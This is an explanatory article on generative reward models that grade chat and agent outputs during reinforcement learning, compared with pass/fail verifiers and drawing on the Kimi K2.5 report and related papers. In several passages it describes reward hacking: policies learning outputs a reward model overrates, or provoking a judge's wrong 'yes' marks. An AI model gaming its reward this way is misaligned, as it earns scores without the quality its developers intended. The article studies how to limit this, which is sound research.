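# Generative reward models as graded evaluators in reinforcement learning for chat and agents, compared with binary verifiers

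## Rewards in language-model training and the place of graded evaluators

A generative reward model (GRM) is a language model that evaluates another language model's work. It reads a request and an output, writes an evaluation of the output, and ends with a score or a ranking. Developers use the result in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns to favor the kinds of attempts that score well. The more familiar way to score attempts is a pass/fail check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a final number matches the answer key. Such checks have worked very well for mathematics and code, but they are of little use for requests like a slide deck or a letter to a landlord, where many outputs would be acceptable and people still clearly prefer some to others.

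The Kimi Team, which develops the Kimi family of language models at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote in its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026) that its generative reward models (GRMs) function "not as binary adjudicators, but as fine-grained evaluators". How much this difference matters depends on how training uses the evaluator's scores.

### From a prompt to an update

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities it computes. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. The model being trained is called the *policy*. For each prompt in a batch, the policy makes several complete attempts, or *rollouts*, which differ because of the random draws. An evaluator gives each rollout a number, the *reward*. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in higher-reward rollouts more probable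 and those in lower-reward rollouts less probable, so the next batch starts from a slightly different policy.

Rollouts are longer for an agent, meaning a model that can call tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, describes a rollout as a series of turns in which the model reasons, calls a tool and receives the result, until it gives its answer in the last turn. The full record is called the *trajectory*. An evaluator may assess the whole trajectory or only the final answer.

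"Better" in this loop means better than the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. In the algorithm of *Kimi K2.5*, the policy generates $K$ rollouts $y_1, \ldots, y_K$ for a prompt $x$, and each rollout's reward counts only relative to the group's mean:

$$A_j = r(x, y_j) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x, y_k)$$

$A_j$ is usually called the *advantage*. Suppose four rollouts attempt a coding problem and two of them pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.5, so the passing programs have an advantage of 0.5 and the failing ones have an advantage of −0.5. The algorithm makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all four pass, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update, even if one program is easy to read and another is a mess.

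The full objective has two more parts. One ignores tokens whose probability has moved too far since the policy generated the rollout, and the other penalises such movement. Neither depends on where the reward came from, so an engineer can swap one evaluator for another without changing the rest of the training setup. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes only the judge between runs, keeping the same policy, data, optimizer and rule for adding up marks. The drawback is that the update receives the evaluator's assessment of a rollout only as a single number.

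### Three sources of reward

The reward can come from fixed code, from a model that outputs only a number, or from a model that writes out its evaluation. Models that output only a number were widely used for chat before rule-based checks became dominant for reasoning tasks.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which behaviour was better. A neural network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward. OpenAI applied the approach to a large language model in 2022 with InstructGPT, where labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt and a *scalar reward model* learned to reproduce their rankings. Such a model outputs a number with no written reasoning. Rewards were already graded before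 GRMs, because a scalar reward model can score one decent answer higher than another.

A scalar reward doesn't show why an answer got 0.7 rather than 0.4, and a developer who wants different standards usually has to collect new preferences and retrain the reward model. The policy also trains against the reward model for thousands of steps and tends to find outputs that the model scores too highly. This is called *reward hacking*, where the reward rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure.

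*Rule-based verifiers* avoid much of this because their criteria are written in code. A program compares the policy's final answer with a known solution, or runs the policy's software against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned long chains of reasoning from simple checks on answers and format. DeepSeek left neural reward models out of the pure reinforcement-learning version, R1-Zero, citing reward hacking. Rule-based verifiers only work for tasks where someone knows the answer or how to test for it.

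GRMs grew out of the practice of asking a strong chatbot to judge other chatbots' answers, which spread in 2023 as a cheap substitute for human raters. In 2024, *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* had a reward model write a critique before it produced its score. *RM-R1* treated judging as a reasoning task, and *Rubrics as Rewards* had a judge mark answers against a checklist written for each question, called a *rubric*, and turned the marks into a training reward. A developer can change a rubric by editing text, and can read the evaluation afterwards. Researchers are still working out whether the written reasons deserve trust. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, a November 2026 paper that cites this whole line of research back to the 2017 work, argues in its title that writing the evaluation out does not settle the problem.

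### Who evaluates, and what comes out

Discussions of GRMs often treat "verifier" as shorthand for a binary check by code and "judge" as shorthand for a graded opinion from a model. Two questions are hiding in there. One is who evaluates, code or a model. The other is what comes out, a pass/fail verdict or a grade. The answers vary independently, and the Kimi reports happen to supply a case for every combination. (The K2 entries come from *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's report on the model before K2.5.)

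| | Binary result | Graded result |
|---|---|---|
| **Code evaluates** | *Kimi K2*: unit tests on programs | *Kimi K2.5*: overlap scores for locating objects in images, edit distance for reading text |
| **A model evaluates** | *Kimi K2*: a safety judge with a success/failure label | *Kimi K2.5*: GRMs for chat and agents |

*Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025), a set of notes on K2's training, describes the rewards for mathematics, coding and logic puzzles as pass/fail. A developer could just as well reward code by the share of unit tests it passes, where each test is a small program that runs the code and compares its behaviour with what it should do.

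Some graded rewards are computed by code. For tasks that ask the model to mark an object in an image, K2.5's reward starts from *intersection over union*, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, which gives 0.67. The reward then combines such partial matches into an F1 score, a standard measure that falls when the model misses objects or marks objects that aren't there. For tasks that ask for a point, the reward falls smoothly with distance from the right spot.

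Text recognition rewards work on the same principle, using normalized edit distance. This is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's transcription into the true text, divided by the length. If a model reads "receipt" as "reciept", two of the seven letters must change, so the reward is about 0.71 under the usual convention of subtracting the normalized distance from one. For counting tasks, the reward depends on how far the model's count is from the true count. All of these rewards are fine-grained, and none requires a language model to do the scoring.

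K2's safety judge is in the bottom left of the table. One model writes prompts meant to lure the policy into unsafe answers, and a judge model labels each attack a success or a failure. Labeling requires understanding the conversation, so a model does it, but the output is binary, like a unit test's. K2.5's developers used the older Kimi K2 as an "LLM verifier" to provide feedback on difficult visual puzzles. This related case is harder to place because they don't specify whether the feedback was a verdict or a grade.

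An evaluator can make binary judgments and still produce a graded reward. In *Small Language Models as Judges*, the baseline judge, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, answers only yes or no to each criterion in a rubric, and a weighted sum turns the answers into one reward. With five equally weighted criteria, the reward can take six values, depending on how many criteria are satisfied. *Dr.Credit* uses a finer version in which the judge can give each criterion any score between 0 and 1 before the weighted average. Both evaluators are graded in the sense that matters for the policy update, which depends on the final number.

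Unlike K2.5's overlap scores, a GRM can give partial credit where no reference answer exists, as with a web page that ought to look good, or where one exists but resemblance to it isn't the point. The overlap score needs the true box and an agreed way to measure distance from it, and edit distance likewise needs the true text. The grades a GRM gives without such a comparison are also the hardest to check, because an odd mark for "helpfulness" may come from a fault in the GRM or an honest difference of taste, whereas an error in a computed overlap is a bug that a programmer can find.

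### What the Kimi K2.5 report describes

According to its developers, K2 had already combined verifiable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model judges its own outputs. On jianyuh's account, the self-critique reward covered subjective tasks such as creative writing and worked by comparing outputs in pairs. Moonshot could also train agents without a GRM. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* presents an earlier search agent trained on outcome rewards, with a discount that favoured shorter routes to a correct answer.

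The step that *Kimi K2.5* announces is one of scope. Its developers applied GRMs beyond conversation, in four settings: chat assistants, coding agents, search agents, and agents that generate artifacts, which are finished products such as web pages or documents. They list six qualities that the GRMs assess:

- helpfulness
- response readiness
- contextual relevance
- appropriate level of detail
- aesthetic quality of generated artifacts
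- strict instruction following

The items on the list differ in how far code can check them. Code can verify part of instruction following, such as whether an answer stayed under 200 words, but aesthetic quality has no obvious test, and the right level of detail depends on who is asking. The developers argue that graded scores capture "nuanced preference gradients" that rules and task-specific verifiers struggle to encode. "Gradients" here means differences in how much people prefer one acceptable output to another, not the calculus gradients used in training. A binary verifier doesn't record these differences when it gives four passing programs the same score of 1.

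The developers used several alternative rubrics, suited to different task contexts, to guard against reward hacking and overfitting to one signal. This could plausibly help, because a trick that earns a high score under one rubric may not work under another. But the protection depends on how the rubrics rotate. If each kind of task is always graded with the same rubric, the policy still faces a fixed target within that kind of task, and nothing in the report rules this out.

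A more basic uncertainty is whether the GRMs supplement rule-based rewards or are used only on tasks without them. The developers write that they apply GRMs "on top of verified reward signals" in all four settings, which would mean that a coding agent's rollout receives both a test result and a grade. But just before that, they describe a reward function that gives a rule-based outcome reward to tasks with verifiable solutions, "such as reasoning and agentic tasks", and uses GRMs for general-purpose tasks. That description suggests each task has only one kind of evaluator.

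The two passages can be reconciled in more than one way. "On top of" may describe the whole training mix, with GRM-scored tasks added to verifiable ones. Or the two kinds of reward may be combined within a single task, and the earlier passage names only the main one. Two details favour the second reading, though neither settles the question. The stronger is the explicit mention of coding and search agents, whose work often has a checkable outcome. The weaker is an appendix on the training environment, which lists a pluggable "Judge module for multi-faceted reward signals".

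No formula in the report contains a GRM term by name, which is the biggest gap for anyone hoping to copy the method. If a developer adds the grade to the test result, a well-presented failure may score close to a plain success, or above it. This can't happen if the grade counts only after the tests pass. The Kimi Team does give formulas for other rewards. The reward for coordinating several agents at once is a weighted sum of three terms, one of which covers the "success and quality" of the solution and could conceivably include a GRM score. The rule for saving tokens multiplies the reward by a length condition and sets its length budget from rollouts whose reward equals exactly 1. That definition makes sense for pass/fail tasks but has no clear meaning for a GRM whose highest grade might be 0.83.

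The developers also don't publish a rubric, although their K2 report did, and they don't define "response readiness". It might mean that the user can use the answer without editing it, or that the answer comes promptly without needless clarifying questions, and these would reward different behaviour. Nor do they disclose the scale of the scores or whether the GRMs score outputs individually or in pairs. The appendices cover contributors, pre-training, infrastructure, the training environment, evaluation settings and worked examples, but none supplies these details. The closest is the one on the training environment, which mentions the Judge module and, briefly, "Agent-as-Judge".

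The most important gap in the evidence for the claim is the lack of an ablation, a comparison of training with and without the GRMs. The Kimi Team ran such comparisons for other choices. It tested three mixtures of image and text data, measured text benchmarks before and after visual reinforcement learning (the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, rose from 84.7% to 86.4%), and found that its token-saving rule cut output length by 25 to 30%. For GRMs, it gives only a design and a rationale. K2.5 scored 75.6% on AdvancedIF, a test of instruction following, compared with 63.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.1% for GPT-5.2. Instruction following is one of the six qualities, but without a run that leaves out the GRMs, the score could be due to other parts of the training.

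### Kimi K3

Moonshot released the successor model in July 2026. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains, at several levels of reasoning effort, but not reward models. Tim Rots, a programmer who set out to rebuild the system from the technical report, lists "an agentic generative reward model" among the parts of the report's post-training framework in the description of his public code, *Kimi K3* reimplementation (2026). This evidence is second-hand, but it makes it very likely that Moonshot kept using GRMs. "Agentic" could mean that the GRM grades agents, as in K2.5, or that it is itself an agent and can, for example, open the web page it has to mark. Rots's description gives no rubrics, score scale or formula for combining rewards.

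K3 changed how rewards reach the finished model. According to arxiviq's newsletter summary of *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained specialized policies for the three domains at low, high and maximum effort, nine in all by Rots's count, and then distilled them into one model. During distillation, the final model generates its own text, and its reward depends on the probabilities that the relevant specialist assigns to that text. If the GRM scored rollouts only during the specialists' training, as this order of events suggests, its grades shaped the released model indirectly, through what the specialists had learned from them.

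## How a generative reward model produces a score

*Kimi K2.5* leaves out scoring details that other developers have published for their own systems. Those systems are similar enough to show how an evaluation proceeds from the input to the number used in training.

### One evaluation from start to finish

*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang et al., 2026) includes a complete evaluation from the data used to train a judge. The input contains a user's request, a rubric with three criteria, and two responses. Response A gives the number 7, and Response B gives the same number in a full sentence.

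The evaluation opens with the rubric's one hard rule, that a response must answer the question explicitly. It then marks all three criteria "Met" for Response A and again for Response B, with a sentence of justification each time. The closing paragraph still ranks B higher, on the grounds that a full sentence is more complete and conversational, and the output ends with the label "Response B". The whole output is 219 tokens long. A program then reads only the label. In the main tests, an output that ends in anything other than one of the two labels is not counted as a vote.

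A GRM that scores one response alone works in much the same way. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, describe its output as a critique $c$ followed by a score $s$. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the probability of that output is

$$p(c, s \mid x, y) = p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x, y, c)$$

The last factor makes the score depend on the critique the GRM has just written. The GRM samples that critique randomly, so the same response may get a 7 on one try and an 8 on the next.

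The GRM's input can also include more than the request and the response. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the extra material into rubrics, references such as an answer key, checklists of required or forbidden features, tools such as a program that runs code, and rules for resolving conflicts in the evidence. Its GRM works like an agent and opens only the material that a task requires. For each criterion it records an observation and an assessment, and fixed code turns its final decision into a score or a choice. A reference can make grading much easier, because the GRM only has to compare the response with an answer key instead of determining the correct answer itself.

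### Where the criteria come from

The simplest option is to use the same criteria for every prompt. This makes the standard easy to inspect, but criteria that suit a factual question may be wrong for a short story. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on Europe. A policy whose reward has come to favor bullet points returns a tidy outline with little analysis.

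Instead of using fixed criteria, Gupta and colleagues have a language model write criteria for each request before it scores anything. They support this with a theorem that, for any finite list of criteria, there is some possible "true quality" that no weighted sum of those criteria predicts at all. The theorem has little practical force because its proof relies on a case built to fail, and such a case could also be built for a list written for a single prompt, since that list is finite too. Gupta and colleagues present the theorem as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as proof that they shouldn't be used.

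If a GRM writes new criteria while scoring each rollout, two rollouts for the same prompt may be judged by different standards, and the gap between their rewards will partly reflect that difference. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing the rubrics before training. GPT-5 wrote them from the prompts alone, and every rollout for a prompt is scored against the same list. GPT-5 was instructed to write criteria that a judge can check one at a time, that overlap little, and that still separate responses when all of them are acceptable. Because GPT-5 wrote each list without seeing what the policy would do, a rubric can miss faults that only appear during training.

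Criteria also vary in how finely they divide quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately. Atomic rubrics go further and reduce each criterion to a true-or-false statement, so the evaluator decides only whether a response meets it.

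### Getting a number out

Four formats are common. The last column shows how many evaluations each needs for a group of eight rollouts.

| Format | What the GRM provides | Reward | Evaluations for eight rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | One number on a scale | That number | 8 |
| Expected score | A probability for every number on the scale | Their weighted average | 8 |
| Pairwise verdicts | The better of two responses | Number or share of wins | 28, if every pair meets once |
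| Criterion checks | Yes or no for each criterion | Weighted share of the criteria | 8, or 8 per criterion if the GRM checks each one separately |

A single score is the easiest to ask for, but it often produces ties. In *IdeaReward* (2026), which tests judges on research ideas, language models limited to whole-number scores often tied in more than 40 to 60% of comparisons. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured ties on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o gave both responses the same score in 17% of pairs, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%. On a 99-point scale, Llama's ties fell to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose to 20%. Tied rollouts have the same advantage, so training can't use any difference in their quality.

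The expected score recovers some of that difference. Before a language model outputs a score, it computes a probability $p(s)$ for each possible score $s$. The usual procedure takes the most likely one. The alternative is to average over the whole scale from 1 to $K$:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{s=1}^{K} s \, p(s)$$

Suppose the GRM puts 60% on a score of 4 for each of two responses. It puts the other 40% on 5 for the first response and on 3 for the second. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the information lost by keeping only the most likely score as a main cause of scores that disagree with the same judge's direct comparisons.

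*Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) explains why asking a GRM for decimal scores makes its probabilities harder to use. A model typically writes "3.8" as three tokens, so the probability of the first token, "3", is not its confidence in any particular score. A model limited to a single digit has to round 3.8 up to 4, but the average of all the digits, weighted by their probabilities, can still be 3.8.

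The same method works on a yes/no question. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A sampled verdict records only "yes" or "no", not this probability. The method needs access to token probabilities, which a commercial service may provide only for the 20 most likely tokens.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the average of the score distribution beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Using the average raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3% without a written explanation, but only from 69.6% to 72.7% when the model wrote one first. The gain was smaller because an explanation narrows the distribution. Once a critique contains the words "the response ignores the second question", the score is largely settled. For GPT-4o, writing an explanation reduced the standard deviation from about 10%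 of the scale to 4%.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, argue that GRMs are better at comparing than at scoring. They trained a scalar reward model and a GRM on the same human preferences. The GRM was clearly better at picking the preferred response from a pair, but most of this advantage disappeared when its token probabilities served as the reward. They therefore use only its verdicts and count each rollout's wins against the others in its group:

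$$r(x, y_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \succ y_j\,]$$

The bracket is 1 if the GRM prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. If the GRM ranks four rollouts consistently, they get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. The verdicts can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. When they do, Wang and colleagues ask for each verdict several times, keep those with the clearest majorities and overrule the ones that conflict with them.

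Their claim that win counts reflect how far apart the responses are is doubtful when rollouts are compared only with each other, because a consistent ranking of four always gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether the responses are nearly identical or very different. Their second method handles this better by comparing every rollout with a set of "anchor" responses from a fixed model, so rollouts of similar quality should beat a similar number of anchors. The anchors, which they present as a way to save computation, do so only if there are few enough of them. Eight rollouts against eight anchors take 64 comparisons, more than the 28 needed to compare all pairs of rollouts.

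Both methods worked better than token probabilities when Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with an 8-billion-parameter GRM. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the policy scored 35.8% with token probabilities, 38.7% with wins inside the group and 39.4% with anchors. AlpacaEval 2 also relies on a language model that compares pairs, so it may favor a policy trained on such comparisons. MATH-500 doesn't have this weakness because its mathematics problems have known answers. The policy scored 41.2% there with token probabilities, 46.4% with wins inside the group and 47.8% with anchors.

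### Adding up yes/no checks

The remaining format splits the evaluation into small questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion $k$ a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion holds and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

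$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The numerator adds the weights of the positive criteria that the response meets to the absolute weights of the negative criteria that it avoids. The denominator is the sum of all absolute weights, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. Here is how three responses would fare under a rubric with four criteria:

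| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Keeps the requested format | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Has the right level of detail | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Opens with praise | −2 | yes | no | no |
| **Weighted reward** | | 8/12 ≈ 0.67 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 12/12 = 1 |
| **All-or-nothing check** | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Response A earns 5 + 3 = 8 points and misses the 2 points for avoiding praise. Response B earns those 2 points plus 5 + 2, for a total of 9. An all-or-nothing check using the same yes/no verdicts would give both responses the same failing score. As with the earlier five-criterion rubric, adding up the binary checks produces a graded score, which here can take ten different values. A pass/fail reward is coarse because it requires a response to meet every criterion, not because it uses yes/no questions.

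Adding up the weights also lets a response offset a major failing by meeting minor criteria. A response that doesn't answer the question but has the right format and level of detail, and no praise, scores 7/12, one point less than Response A. An empty response still scores 2/12 because it doesn't open with praise. A developer can raise the first weight, but as long as the reward is a plain sum, meeting enough minor criteria will offset part of a failure. For partial success on a single criterion, Weng and colleagues add a third verdict, "part", which is worth half the weight.

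A judge can still get individual criteria wrong when the evaluation is split up. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models on medical responses. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92.1% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on only 61.9%. Nearly all of the Qwen model's errors were giving credit where the majority gave none. In the example above, one wrong "yes" on the first criterion adds 5/12 to the reward, and a policy in training can learn to provoke such errors.

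### Who weighs the criteria

In a weighted sum, the developer decides beforehand how much each criterion matters. Alternatively, the developer can show the GRM the criteria and let it make the overall judgment, as in the evaluation of the two sevens. A weighted sum would have given both responses full marks. In its closing paragraph, the GRM broke the tie by calling Response B more conversational, a quality that none of the three criteria covered.

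This judgment made a distinction that the rubric couldn't capture, but it also introduced a standard that nobody had chosen. A developer who doesn't read the evaluations might not notice that training now rewards a conversational tone, whereas the weights in a sum are visible to anyone. But a sum adds up separate checks, and Weng and colleagues point out that these can miss how the parts of a response interact. For example, two paragraphs may each satisfy a criterion and still contradict each other.

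Their own system uses both. A judge marks the rubric criteria, and their weighted sum gives a score $s_r$. In a separate evaluation without the rubric, the judge gives the response an overall mark from 0 to 10, which becomes a score $s_g$ between 0 and 1. For prompts without requirements that code can check, the reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + \alpha\, s_g}{1 + \alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much the overall mark counts. Weng and colleagues reduce $\alpha$ steadily during reinforcement learning, so the explicit criteria count more toward the end.

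The judge Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 80.0% on RewardBench v2 on its own and 85.1% with the full system, which also runs code checks where a prompt allows them. This is decent evidence for adding structure to a judge, but it doesn't settle whether to set the weights explicitly or leave the weighing to the judge. The comparison changes several things at once, and part of the gain may come from GPT-5, whose rubrics give the smaller model a description of what a good response contains. The case for explicit weights is stronger when a developer can list what matters, because mistakes in the weights are easier to find and correct. The GRM's overall judgment is most useful for comparing responses that already satisfy the list.

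### Asking more than once

Because the critique is sampled randomly, a developer can have the GRM evaluate the same response several times and combine the results, usually by averaging scores or taking a majority vote on verdicts. This reduces the influence of an unlucky critique on the reward. Averaging also makes the scale finer. A single whole-number score from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, while the average of eight such scores has 73.

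In an early example, DeepSeek tested its chat model as a GRM on RewardBench (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The model averaged 87.0% with one vote and 89.6% with six. With the extra votes, accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at 96.9%, but accuracy on reasoning rose from 84.3% to 89.2%. DeepSeek then used the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions during training.

Voting reduces noise, but it can't remove a bias that appears in every critique. If a judge had an 87% chance of being right on every pair and each try were independent, a majority of five votes would be right about 98% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 scored far lower than that with six votes, so it must have made most of its mistakes repeatedly. Gains also differ between models. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), eight votes raised the specialized judge DeepSeek-GRM only from 69.9% to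 70.6%.

Song and colleagues had more success with averaged scores. Their 32-billion-parameter GRM's average across four benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 79.6% with two samples and 81.4% with eight. Ties fell from 8.2% of comparisons to 2.3% with two samples and 0.47% with eight. They consider the reduction in ties a key reason for the improvement, which suggests that voting helps partly by making the scale finer.

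### What a written evaluation costs

On four test sets, the judge that Yuan and colleagues use as their baseline generates between 582 and 721 tokens to compare two responses. A scalar reward model generates none. In a reinforcement learning step with 128 prompts and eight rollouts for each, comparing every pair of rollouts for the same prompt once requires 3,584 evaluations. At 650 tokens each, that is about 2.3 million tokens, or almost 19 million with eight votes per pair.

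Scoring responses individually can reduce evaluation time. Song and colleagues' GRM, which does this, took 210 seconds per training step to evaluate responses, compared with 560 for RM-R1, which compares pairs. Their GRM took 22 hours longer to train but saved 61 hours in the reinforcement learning that followed. When they used the saved time to collect four votes per response, it also produced a better policy than RM-R1 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro with the same amount of compute.

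A more drastic way to save computation is to drop the critique, but the evidence on how this affects performance is mixed. Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version that outputs only a score, and it averaged 71.6% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 74.0% for the version with critiques. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when they used expected scores, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 scoring tests. Training probably accounts for some of the difference. Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the critiques, while Wang, Zhang and Choi asked 2024 models to write a brief explanation.

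Yuan and colleagues also trained a verdict-only judge on the same data as their baseline. With one vote, its accuracy averaged about 70% across the four test sets, compared with 67% for the judge that writes out its evaluation. With five votes, both reached about 72%. On this evidence, the hundreds of extra tokens in a written evaluation did little to improve accuracy, though developers can read the evaluation when a reward looks wrong.

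LatentGRM carries out the intermediate steps of an evaluation in vectors instead of words. During training, an encoder reads a written evaluation and compresses about eight tokens at a time into a vector, a list of numbers that the model can take as input in place of a token. The splits fall at the ends of clauses and criteria where possible. The judge learns to generate the vectors in sequence and then output "Response A" or "Response B". It needs 64 to 79 steps per evaluation on four test sets, and with five votes it takes between a sixth and a seventh of the baseline's time. Its average accuracy over eight test sets was 69.0%, compared with 68.1% for the baseline.

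People can't read these vectors directly, so Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to turn them back into text. In 94% of the test cases with a complete set of marks, it recovered the mark for every criterion. But those vectors came from the encoder, which had read the original evaluation. When the judge generates its own vectors, there is no original to check the reconstruction against. There is indirect evidence that the judge's vectors carry the criteria. When the researchers rewrote one criterion to favor a particular response and passed on only the resulting vectors, the preference still moved toward that response. They tested LatentGRM on benchmarks of response pairs and have not yet used it as the reward for training a policy.

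## What graded scores change in the policy update

The update compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt, so a GRM's scores affect the update only through their differences within that group. The effect of a given difference depends on whether the training algorithm rescales the group's scores first.

### Two formulas for the advantage

The algorithm in *Kimi K2.5* doesn't rescale. Its advantage is simply a rollout's reward minus the group's mean, $r_j - \bar r$.

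Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024, also divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

In practice, the denominator includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero when all the scores in a group are equal. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this version.

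GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which puts all groups on one scale. If four of eight rollouts pass a test, each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.5 before the division and 1 after it. If only one passes, its advantage rises from 0.875 to 2.65, so the division increases the weight of rare successes relative to common ones.

### Groups that teach nothing

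When the rollouts in a group all pass a binary verifier, as in the earlier coding example, or all fail it, both formulas give them advantages of zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the policy update.

How often this happens depends on the task's difficulty. If each rollout passes independently with probability $p$, a group of eight is uniform with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. This probability is under 1% when the policy passes half the time, 43% when it passes 90% of the time, and 92% when it passes 99% of the time. The formula is symmetric, so 92% of groups are also wasted when the policy passes only 1% of the time.

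*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case in which only 21 of 6,000 answers received a non-zero pass/fail reward. The answers came in groups of six, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups contained only zero rewards and provided no learning signal. Answers with rubric scores of 0.92, 0.89 and 0.88 were among those that received zero. Two graded versions of the reward were non-zero for 62.2% of answers.

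Even a coarse grade can recover some of this information. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats a pass/fail verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and two answers' hidden scores move from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.8. The answers are now much further apart, but the verdicts are still one fail and one pass. A third grade adds a second cutoff, which some scores will cross. Cole constructed 14 such changes from a judge's marks on mathematics and science answers. Three grades revealed all 14, while pass/fail verdicts revealed none.

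Cole recommends at least three grades, such as 0, 0.5 and 1 for criteria that a response doesn't meet, partly meets or fully meets. Weng and colleagues use the same scale, with "part" as the middle verdict. The statistical model behind Cole's argument fit the mathematics and science data only roughly and failed on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. The case for exactly three grades is therefore weaker on the open-ended tasks where GRMs are most useful.

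### Small gaps and noise

Now suppose eight rollouts all pass, and a GRM grades them 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The table compares these grades with the binary verifier's verdicts and with a set of grades whose gaps are one-tenth as large.

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Best rollout's advantage, undivided | Best rollout's advantage, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
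| 1 for all eight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 down to 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 1.63 |
| 0.72 down to 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 1.63 |

With the original grades, both formulas let the policy learn from a group that would have given it no signal under a binary verifier. When the gaps between grades are ten times smaller, the undivided advantage also shrinks tenfold, while GRPO's stays at 1.63.

Scaling up small gaps is a problem if they come from the GRM's own randomness. A GRM whose score shifts by 0.02 depending on which critique it writes could easily reverse the order of rollouts in the last row, and GRPO would train on that order as strongly as on the clear differences in the row above. A binary verifier stops contributing to the update once the policy has mastered a task, but a GRM can keep contributing because GRPO scales any remaining score difference up to full strength.

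The undivided form avoids this, but it can also give too little weight to useful differences. If a GRM consistently ranks the best rollout first but uses only a narrow part of its scale, the score gaps are informative but small, so the undivided advantages have little effect on the update.

### When good outputs all get the same mark

GRMs tend to score good outputs within a narrow range. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that plan trips and write research reports. As a policy improves, its trajectories become more alike, and a GRM that scores them one at a time may put them all between 0.8 and 0.9. For an example query, they scored the same group of trajectories repeatedly. A single trajectory's score varied about as much from one evaluation to the next as scores varied between trajectories. Since the differences between trajectories in any one round include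 that randomness, very little of the spread may have reflected quality.

Averaging several scores per rollout reduces the noise only slowly. Even if the errors are independent, halving their size takes four evaluations.

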